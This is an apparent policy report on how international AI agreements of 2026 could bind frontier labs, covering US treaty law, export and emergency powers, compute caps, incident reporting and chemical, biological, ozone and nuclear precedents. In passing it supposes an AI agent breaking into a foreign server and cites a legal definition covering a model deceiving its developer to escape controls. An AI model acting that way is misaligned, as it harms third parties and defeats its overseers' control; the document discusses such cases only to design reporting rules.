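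At the second Pax Silica summit, in June, 35 governments signed a further statement that leans against restrictions on labs, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, wider access to computing power, and investment in data centres. They want companies to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" AI, and welcome both open and closed models. The statement does not prevent a signatory from regulating a lab, but a company opposing a new licensing law could cite it against a government that signed it.

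The newest pact is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The published declaration has ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early coverage, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, reported nine. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

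Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text of the declaration. The signatories agree that they should protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Model weights could fit this description, although the declaration does not mention them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The governments also plan working groups on five proposed topics, including supply-chain cooperation, security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

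The declaration is aimed at outsiders' access to technology. It does not limit what a member's own labs may train, require anyone to test a model, or create an inspector. The first category mentions technology whose "misuse" could endanger the signatories, which might cover a dangerous model built by an American or British company. But the phrase only helps define what is sensitive and requires nothing of the developer. A member government could use the shared definition to write new rules on theft or exports. A lab might then have to guard its weights more closely or turn away some customers, but it could continue to make its models more capable.

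China objected to the declaration even though it does not name China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said her government opposed exclusive groups and divisions along ideological lines, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country. Chinese officials have reason to doubt this, since the United States already restricts chip exports to China and now wants its partners to cooperate on enforcement. The pacts could therefore make it harder to negotiate a limit on development that covers Chinese labs.

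### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement and parties | Legal status | What it asks of a lab | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention: 21 signatories | Treaty | Depends on how each party regulates companies | Conference of the Parties, once in force | Not in force; only the EU had ratified by 23 October |
| Bletchley and later summit declarations: governments | Political commitments | Encouragement to develop AI safely | Nobody | Most recent summit held in February 2026 |
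| Seoul commitments: 20 companies | Voluntary company promises | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks pass the lab's own threshold | Mainly the lab itself | Uneven compliance |
| Hiroshima code: G7 governments | Voluntary code | Test models, report incidents and protect weights | OECD publishes reports but does not inspect labs | Reporting since 2025 |
| Network of government AI institutes: ten founding members | Technical cooperation | Access to models, usually by consent | Individual institutes test models | Renamed in December 2025 |
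| UN panel and Global Dialogue: UN members | Created by a General Assembly resolution | Nothing | Nobody | Advice and discussion only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization: proposed by China | Proposal | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | Announced in July 2025 |
| Pax Silica: 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Political commitment | No direct duty | Each government enforces its own rules | Expanded in June 2026 |
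| San Francisco Declaration: ten governments | Political commitment | No direct duty; may lead to tighter security or export rules | Each government | Signed on 15 November; working groups planned |

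## How a promise between states becomes an order to a company

In the hypothetical case, State A needed authority under its own law to stop a lab. An American president might find that authority in the agreement itself, in a new act of Congress or in existing statutes. How much new legislation an agreement needs depends largely on its form.

### Four forms of American commitment

American lawyers use "treaty" only for those binding agreements that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present approve them. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate can also attach conditions that the president must accept in order to ratify (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2023). Presidents now seldom use this process, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) puts Senate-approved treaties at less than 7% of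 American agreements since the Second World War era.

Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary legislation in both houses, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement. It can also authorise agreements before they are negotiated, as the CLOUD Act of 2018 did for data-sharing with certain foreign governments. An agreement approved by legislation could bind a lab soonest, because the same bill can name a regulator and set fines. Scholars disagree about whether legislation can replace a Senate-approved treaty on every subject. Mulligan cites the law professor John Yoo, who argued that arms control requires a treaty and international commerce does not. A cap on training compute could count as either, since it limits both a commercial product and a technology with military uses. Judges have so far avoided the question, usually by dismissing the lawsuits that raised it.

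A president can also make a binding agreement alone, using the office's constitutional powers, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Lower courts have ranked such agreements below federal statutes when the subject belongs to Congress, as the regulation of commerce does. The best precedent for a president who wanted to go further is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Iran over frozen assets and legal claims. The justices relied on Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims by agreement. Presidents have no similar history of limiting private research by agreement with a rival country.

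Some presidents have claimed the power to sign an agreement that no statute authorises, provided they can carry it out under existing statutes. The Obama administration defended the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement partly on this ground, and critics replied that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress. Even if the critics are wrong, a president could use this power to promise only what officials can already order under those statutes.

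The last form, the political commitment, gives the president no new legal power, and the president can abandon it without asking Congress. It can still affect companies greatly where the president already has power to act. Brookings' *Use and abuse of non-binding international agreements* lists the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example. President Obama carried out that deal by waiving sanctions under existing statutes, and companies made plans to invest in Iran until President Trump restored the sanctions in 2018.

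The AI understandings that the United States and China published in September 2026 are also political commitments. Congress may still have a right to see more of them than the public has. A law passed in 2022 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments every month and to identify any new legal authority needed to carry them out. If the incident channel qualifies, the State Department would have to tell Congress whether the channel needs a reporting law.

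### When a treaty needs a law

The leading case on this question concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. Officials had not told him of his right to ask his consulate for help. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations in dozens of such cases, including his, and that the prisoners were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum in which he told state courts to give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused, and in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's memorandum bound them.

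Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the Court's majority read this as a promise that Congress and the president would act later. Lawyers call such a provision non-self-executing, meaning that courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes an implementing law. A treaty in which the United States "undertakes to ensure" that its labs stay below a compute limit would probably have the same weakness. A clause stating that no person in either country may train above the limit would be more likely to bind labs directly, but the Senate could prevent this by declaring the clause non-self-executing when it consented to the treaty.

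Even if a clause were directly binding, Congress would have to pass a law before anyone could punish a lab for violating it. According to Mulligan, lower courts have held or suggested that a treaty alone cannot create criminal liability, spend public money or raise revenue. The United States would still be bound under international law, so if Congress refused to act, China could complain of a breach even though OpenAI had broken no American law. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued in 1796 over whether Congress has a duty to carry out a treaty, and no court has settled the question.

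The Court judged Bush's memorandum using a scheme from the 1952 steel seizure case, which stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War. Under that scheme, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. The Court placed Bush in the weakest position because the Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect by themselves, and he was trying to give them that effect on his own. But the majority added that a president may comply with such a treaty by other lawful means. If a president had promised to limit American labs, those means would be the statutes already in force.

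### How far an implementing law may reach

Congress can probably regulate frontier training without a treaty, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce and the labs sell nationwide. A treaty would add to its power only if a court found that the subject belonged to the states. Two federal courts once struck down laws protecting migratory birds because states controlled the wildlife within their borders. The United States then made a treaty about the birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Some later judges have criticised the reasoning, but the Court has not overturned the decision.

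In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court narrowed a law that implements a treaty without limiting Congress's power to pass such laws. Federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, after she spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox, door handles and car of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. All nine justices sided with Bond, according to SCOTUSblog. The majority assumed that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a local assault because, as the American Society of International Law noted, the text gave no clear indication that it should.

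Anyone drafting a compute law would therefore do well to define forbidden training runs in FLOP and say which companies and kinds of training the law covers. The assumption in *Bond* protects matters that U.S. states traditionally handle, and frontier training is not one of them. The assumption is a greater threat to a broad law against misusing AI, because prosecutors might apply that law to an ordinary fraud.

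Congress could also override an earlier treaty by passing an act that permits larger runs, because American courts apply the more recent of two conflicting federal rules. The labs could then resume training, and the United States would be in breach of its promise.

### What a president can already order

None of the four main powers available to a president clearly covers an American lab that trains a model in the United States on its own chips. These powers are much stronger when something or someone crosses a border.

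The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports from the United States, later shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programmes and intelligence services. A lab running its own chips in Texas does none of these things. The government could come closer to stopping a training run by using the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. If the Commerce Department required a licence for such releases, a lab might lose the work of many of its engineers and have to delay a run, but its American staff could lawfully continue. The June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted access to finished models, so it is a poor precedent for stopping the training of new ones.

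The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president stronger tools. To use them, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, according to the statute as quoted in The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*.

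On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* that the majority distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress. The decision left the rest of the act in place, so a president can still freeze foreign assets or prohibit dealings with a foreign company. The lawyers Eggspuehler and Krebs add that the Court did not examine whether the declared emergencies were real, so the ruling gives little guidance on what counts as an emergency.

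IEEPA could probably be used to stop a Chinese company from training a model on rented American chips, because a foreign company plainly has an interest in that transaction. Using it to stop OpenAI would be much harder. Government lawyers might point to a foreign investor in the lab or its data centre, but they would have to explain why a partial foreign stake let the president halt the whole training run. They would also have to identify a foreign threat, even though the danger might come from the lab's own model. The tariff ruling makes these arguments riskier. ASU Law's *IEEPA Does Not Authorize Revenue-Raising Import Duties* recounts that the Court stressed two points: no president had used the act for tariffs before, and Congress would have granted such an extraordinary power expressly. A lab could make both points against an order to stop domestic research.

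Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could therefore claim so much of a cloud company's capacity that a lab had to postpone its training run. But Congress wrote the act to get things made, so a court might be sceptical of a defence order whose real purpose was to keep chips away from a lab. The lab could also resume once the order ended. The criminal penalties for defying an order are small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so it is a weak basis for a long agreement.

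The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could use the power again to learn that a large run was under way, but would need separate authority to stop it.

Procurement conditions influence a lab only if it wants the government as a customer. An agency could refuse to buy from any company that trained a model above an agreed limit. A lab with large defence contracts might comply, but one that expected to earn more from a larger model could turn down the contract and train the model anyway. Courts may also reject conditions that have little connection to the purchase. Several federal courts blocked President Biden's attempt to require government contractors' staff to be vaccinated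 against Covid-19, partly because they doubted that purchasing law authorized the requirement.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied mainly on consent. Trump signed its accord with the six AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. It sets out four steps for each company:

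1. Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

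The first step applies during training, which most government oversight does not cover. But the accord sets no limit on a model's size or capabilities, so a company could find alarming abilities, record them, strengthen its controls and carry on. Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that it also provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards together, but until those standards exist, two auditors could approve very different controls.

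The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. For now, a company that hires no auditor faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. If it advertised safeguards it did not have, the Federal Trade Commission might also act against it for deceiving consumers. The commission would be punishing the false claim, so the company could avoid this by openly withdrawing its promise.

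Other parts of the administration's policy also depend on the companies' consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the June executive order set the voluntary period of access before release at 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts. In a deal with China, Washington would be relying on the companies' promises to meet its own obligations. If xAI withdrew, the president could press it to return but could not take it to court for leaving.

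### Britain, the European Union and China

A British prime minister can ratify a treaty more easily than an American president. The government negotiates the treaty and lays it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block ratification by repeatedly objecting. Ratification does not change domestic law, so the treaty can bind Google DeepMind in London only if Parliament passes an act or ministers use powers under an existing one. A government with a solid majority can usually get a bill through the Commons, so passing an act depends mainly on whether the government wants to.

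In the EU, the difficulty is deciding who may conclude the agreement. The Council of member-state ministers authorises the negotiations, which the Commission usually conducts. The Council then concludes the agreement, in most cases after the European Parliament has consented. The EU can act without separate ratification by its members when an agreement would affect common EU rules such as the AI Act. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so a compute cap presented as arms control might need approval by all 27. The EU would also need new legislation to enforce the cap, because the AI Act requires companies to report large models and manage their risks but does not forbid a training run because of its size alone.

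China's constitution authorizes the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, to ratify treaties and important agreements. The Communist Party controls the process, so the committee would be very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi had accepted. The government can then issue regulations, but it often doesn't need to wait for them. Large companies have Party committees, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in some technology firms. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

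This influence means Beijing could stop a training run at DeepSeek faster than Washington could stop one at OpenAI, but it could reverse the instruction just as quickly. An American negotiator would have reason to ask for a published Chinese law even if a phone call would work, because outsiders can read the law and notice when it changes.

### Reporting an incident to Beijing

The US-China incident channel needs much less legal power than a limit on training. But, as Triolo pointed out, it depends on each government first requiring its labs to report serious incidents. Suppose an agent built by an American lab breaks into a company's server in Shanghai, copies some files and hurts nobody. The lab discovers this the next morning.

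The lab's clearest reporting duty might come from California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The lab could argue that the Shanghai break-in meets neither description. If it did report, it would report to the California Office of Emergency Services, which has no role in the channel. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour deadline, is due to take effect in January 2027.

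European law would help only indirectly. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but the EU is not a party to the channel. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, most within four hours. Those rules mainly cover attacks on an operator's own network and failures in it, so a Chinese lab whose agent entered an American server might conclude that it had nothing to report.

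A federal law could close the gap in American law by requiring labs to tell one office, within a day or so, whenever an agent enters a foreign system without permission. Congress could borrow the definition of an "SI control incident" that American agencies published in October. Triolo told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could sit in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. The staff would decide whether the incident met the threshold agreed with China. The president would need no further law to notify China, since communicating with foreign governments is already part of the president's job.

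The law would also have to say what officials may pass on. A federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and a useful warning might describe how the agent worked, which may be a trade secret. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Labs would probably also ask Congress to stop victims from using the labs' reports as evidence in lawsuits, because otherwise a prompt report could help victims win damages.

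A president who did not want to wait for Congress could try to require reports from labs under the Defense Production Act's power to collect information, as Biden did for training runs. Labs might object that the act concerns the country's capacity to produce for defence, which has little to do with an agent's behaviour in Shanghai. The order would still be easier to defend than an order to stop training, since it would only require the lab to tell the government what had happened.

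### Capping training compute

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company under their authority may use more than a certain number of FLOP to train a model. They would carry out the same promise quite differently.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two-thirds of the Senate, or a bill in both houses | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
| Domestic rule | Act of Congress prohibiting runs above the cap | National law or government regulation |
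| Agency | Probably the Commerce Department | Probably the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry |
| Penalty | Court orders, fines and prison for deliberate breaches | Fines, suspension of business or loss of permits |
| Court challenge | Likely, on constitutional grounds | Unlikely to get a hearing |

The Commerce Department is the natural American choice because it already employs export investigators and AI testers, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put its new body there. A deliberate breach of export law can bring a criminal fine of $1 million, but that would mean little to a lab spending hundreds of millions on a training run. A fine tied to worldwide turnover, like the EU's, would be a stronger deterrent. The agency would also need the power to ask a judge for an immediate order to stop the run, since a fine imposed two years later would leave the lab with the finished model.

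An American lab would probably sue before the law took effect. It could rely on the First Amendment, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech. The government would answer that the cap limits the number of calculations regardless of the model's output, and courts accept such neutral rules more readily if officials can show a real danger. The lab might also argue that the cap takes its property without compensation by leaving expensive chips idle, but this argument looks weaker because the lab could still use the chips to serve customers or train smaller models. Congress would have to respect these constitutional limits even when carrying out an agreement with China.

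Updating the compute cap could cause more trouble than setting it. The two governments might want a joint committee to lower the cap as labs learned to do more with less compute. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as law it could enforce against an American agency. Likewise, a committee's new cap might not bind American labs until the Commerce Department adopted it as a regulation. Congress would have to either authorise such changes in advance and give the department a standard for making them, or pass a new law each time.

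Chinese labs would have far less room to resist. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies challenge particular official decisions in court, but not generally binding regulations or acts of state in foreign affairs. A Chinese lab could dispute a finding that it had exceeded the cap, but it would be challenging its own government over a promise Xi had made.

Because of this difference, the cap could take effect in one country before the other. China could have its rule in force within weeks, while an American judge might suspend the act of Congress for months while hearing a challenge to it. Chinese labs would then be restricted while American labs kept training. The governments could avoid this by agreeing that the cap starts only when both have confirmed that their domestic laws are in force. They would also have to decide what happens if a court later strikes down the American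 law.

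## How earlier treaties bound private industry

The United States has left a gap of this kind between a treaty and its own companies before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit commercial plants, took effect on 29 April 1997 with the United States as a member. Congress passed the implementing law 18 months later, and the government did not publish its rules for companies until 30 December 1999 (Federal Register, 1999). By then, inspectors were visiting chemical plants in other countries.

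American chemical companies, the makers of ozone-destroying gases and the nuclear industry all eventually complied with treaties. Drug companies never had to accept biological inspections, because governments abandoned a plan for them in 2001. The reasons the other industries complied help predict what a frontier lab might accept.

### Listing chemicals and visiting plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, which help decide what companies must report.

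Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that companies do not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals produced in large quantities for legitimate uses, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Many other plants that make organic chemicals must also report, because their owners could switch them to weapons work. Companies report to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

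At the end of 2024 the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries. Of these, 5,072 were large enough to inspect, and inspectors made 200 visits that year. The last column below shows the number of sites per visit.

| Type of plant | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
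| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Most of the problems found by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) were poor paperwork. They recorded no uncertainties in 2024, but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 visits they recommended adding information to the declaration. Trade records were worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 shipments between members that governments declared above the reporting threshold. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and will return to that number in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*.

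Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), no government has ever requested one. Syria joined in 2013 but still used chemical weapons and tried for years to hide the extent of its programme. The inspectors saw through this, but they could never verify that Syria's declaration was complete. The routine system works better on companies than on a government determined to cheat.

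Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not passed the laws that would bind their companies. The OPCW (2025) found that 130 members had laws covering all the initial measures, 36 had partial laws, and 27 had passed none or had not reported any. This would be less of a problem for an AI treaty, because nearly all the frontier labs are in a handful of countries.

### What American companies got in return

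The 1998 act, which prosecutors later used against Carol Anne Bond, gives companies considerable protection against inspections. A plant's owner may refuse an inspection for any reason or none. The government must then ask a judge for an administrative warrant and show, among other things, that the plant has to report and that the OPCW chose it properly. The U.S. Congress limited the routine inspections these warrants can compel to one a year at each Schedule 2 or 3 site, and to 20 a year nationwide at Schedule 3 and other chemical plants. The government needs a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection, with probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A company that blocks an authorised inspection faces a fine of up to $25,000 a day, and a person who does so knowingly can go to prison for up to a year.

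Inspectors may not look at pricing, sales, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it, and they may not send samples to a foreign laboratory. An FBI agent accompanies every team. Staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that a company can admit inspectors without also having its pollution checked. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation, and once it has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it. An official who deliberately leaks confidential business information can go to prison for five years.

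The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention doesn't let governments refuse a challenge inspection on those grounds, so a president could follow American law and still break the treaty. If Congress copied this clause into an AI law, the president could keep inspectors out of any data centre that did defence work, and China would probably want the same exemption for its own data centres.

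Companies had worried about trade secrets, legal liability, lost trade and the cost of compliance, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Congress's research office, the OTA, accepted that intrusive inspections could expose valuable secrets but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for them. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had helped negotiators design and rehearse the inspections, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

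The association also had a commercial reason for supporting the convention. Members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after 28 April 2000. If the United States had stayed out, American companies would have lost their customers for these chemicals in every member country. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk. Joining didn't require any company to give up a profitable product, because none sold chemical weapons commercially.

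### Why biology was harder

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, regular visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the draft even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons in full.

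Mahley's main objection was that nobody could list the right sites to inspect. A plant that makes the ingredients of chemical weapons needs special equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials, so an undeclared one would look suspicious once found. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said they changed often. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

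Mahley thought the visits would also expose trade secrets. A rival could work out the size of a company's market from its production capacity, or copy an efficient factory layout. A company that used the draft's safeguards to hide such things might appear to be hiding a weapon. Some delegations wanted to delete all references to confidential business information. Mahley also feared for American research on defences against biological attack, and he objected to demands that members give up their separate export controls.

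Drug companies shared the concern about secrets. Their American trade association, PhRMA, had opposed routine visits and would accept inspections only in response to a specific suspicion. A company may spend years developing the microbe that makes its drug, and a competitor could grow an unlimited supply from a few stolen cells, so their theft would give away much more than the theft of a drum of chemicals.

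The American rejection may not have been the only reason the protocol failed. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway because some governments wanted to weaken the convention. Before the United States rejected the draft, the Arms Control Association argued that it was generous to the country and would make a secret weapons programme harder to run. James Leonard, a former US ambassador, told a House hearing that completing the protocol would serve American interests despite its flaws, according to USINFO (2001). The government probably gave more weight to industry's fears because it expected the visits to find nothing. If officials had believed the inspections would catch cheats, they might have asked drug companies to accept some risk, as they had asked chemical companies.

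### Phasing out a product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further than the weapons treaties by making companies stop selling something profitable. It covered CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, which destroy the ozone layer. The protocol limits each country's production and its consumption, which the treaty calculates as follows:

consumption = production + imports − exports

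Each gas has a weight that reflects how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, would count 140 tonnes of production. Governments could divide their national totals among companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave each producer a quota based on its output in 1986.

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries first agreed to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level and then halve them by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, and in 1992 they moved the CFC deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received help from a Multilateral Fund, which has since spent several billion dollars, much of it on converting factories.

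The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a producer could not avoid the rules by moving to a country that had not joined. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, this removed the competitive advantage of staying out.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, at first resisted regulation but later backed the Montreal Protocol. It had patented a process for making a leading substitute in 1980, as Dialogue Earth notes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a better market for replacements. It also cites the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation as important factors. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in the 1970s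 while many foreign producers carried on, so DuPont had reason to prefer a treaty to another law that applied only at home.

The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors of its own, which became a problem when scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, years after production should have ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The members' own reviews found weaknesses in the protocol's institutions, according to EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group. The scientists could detect the cheating because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

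### Nuclear material and the supplier's consent

Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised never to acquire them and have accepted checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The basic check is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant, which may be a private company, records its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements:

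material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the missing 3 kg could be due to theft or measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

This method cannot find a plant the government never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered Iraq had run a large secret programme while under safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear industry, including some equipment factories that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau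 of Industry and Security says it runs the industry side of the protocol and also handles chemical inspections and export controls.

Countries that supply nuclear technology often keep some control over how it is used after the sale. Since 1978 American law has generally required the buyer's government to get US consent before it passes American material to another country, enriches it or reprocesses it to extract plutonium. These rights extend to plutonium produced in an American-supplied reactor, even if the uranium came from elsewhere. The United States can demand the material back if the buyer tests a bomb or breaks its safeguards agreement. Australia attaches similar conditions to its uranium. Uranium from different suppliers mixes during processing, so officials treat an equivalent quantity as Australian and track it in their accounts.

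The United States could sell AI chips on similar terms. A buyer would need American consent to resell them or to use them for a training run above an agreed size. Washington could also claim some control over any model trained on the chips, by analogy with the plutonium rule. That claim would be much harder to enforce, because a chip inventory would not reveal that a lab had copied its model weights. Nuclear buyers also return regularly for fuel and parts, whereas a chip can work for years without the seller's help. The seller would still keep some leverage, because a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying newer chips.

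### Costs that rivals share

Researchers have compared AI with all of these weapons regimes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from case studies of security agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" has met considerable criticism, and that several proposals instead combine features of different institutions. Combining them makes sense because no single treaty created all the conditions that made companies comply.

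Chemical companies and CFC producers could accept new costs more easily because their competitors had to bear them too. Chemical companies also kept their products, and DuPont had a replacement to sell. A cap on training compute, even if it bound every lab, would make each one give up its next and probably most valuable model. A lab could still sell its existing models or build products around them, but this might not replace the lost income.

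The chemical treaty is a closer precedent for an agreement on testing and incident reports. Labs would pay for the paperwork and inspections but could keep selling their models. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for tighter rules, which suggests that some labs would accept shared duties of this kind. Those calls are weaker evidence that a lab would accept a cap, especially if a competitor had already trained a larger model.

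### What an inspector would see and count

A thief would need only one copy of a model's weights, just as a thief would need only one sample of a drug company's microbe. AI inspectors might also want the kind of research data that the American chemical law normally puts off limits. The access they need would depend largely on what the agreement restricts. To check a compute cap, inspectors would need chip counts, electricity records and logs of the training run, and they might never have to open the weights. To check a limit on dangerous capabilities, someone would have to run the model, which would make it harder to address the lab's fear of losing its secrets.

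China's record with chemical inspections is mildly encouraging. The OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in the country in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. China has therefore let international inspectors into commercial plants for years, although a chemical plant is much less sensitive than a data centre that trains frontier models.

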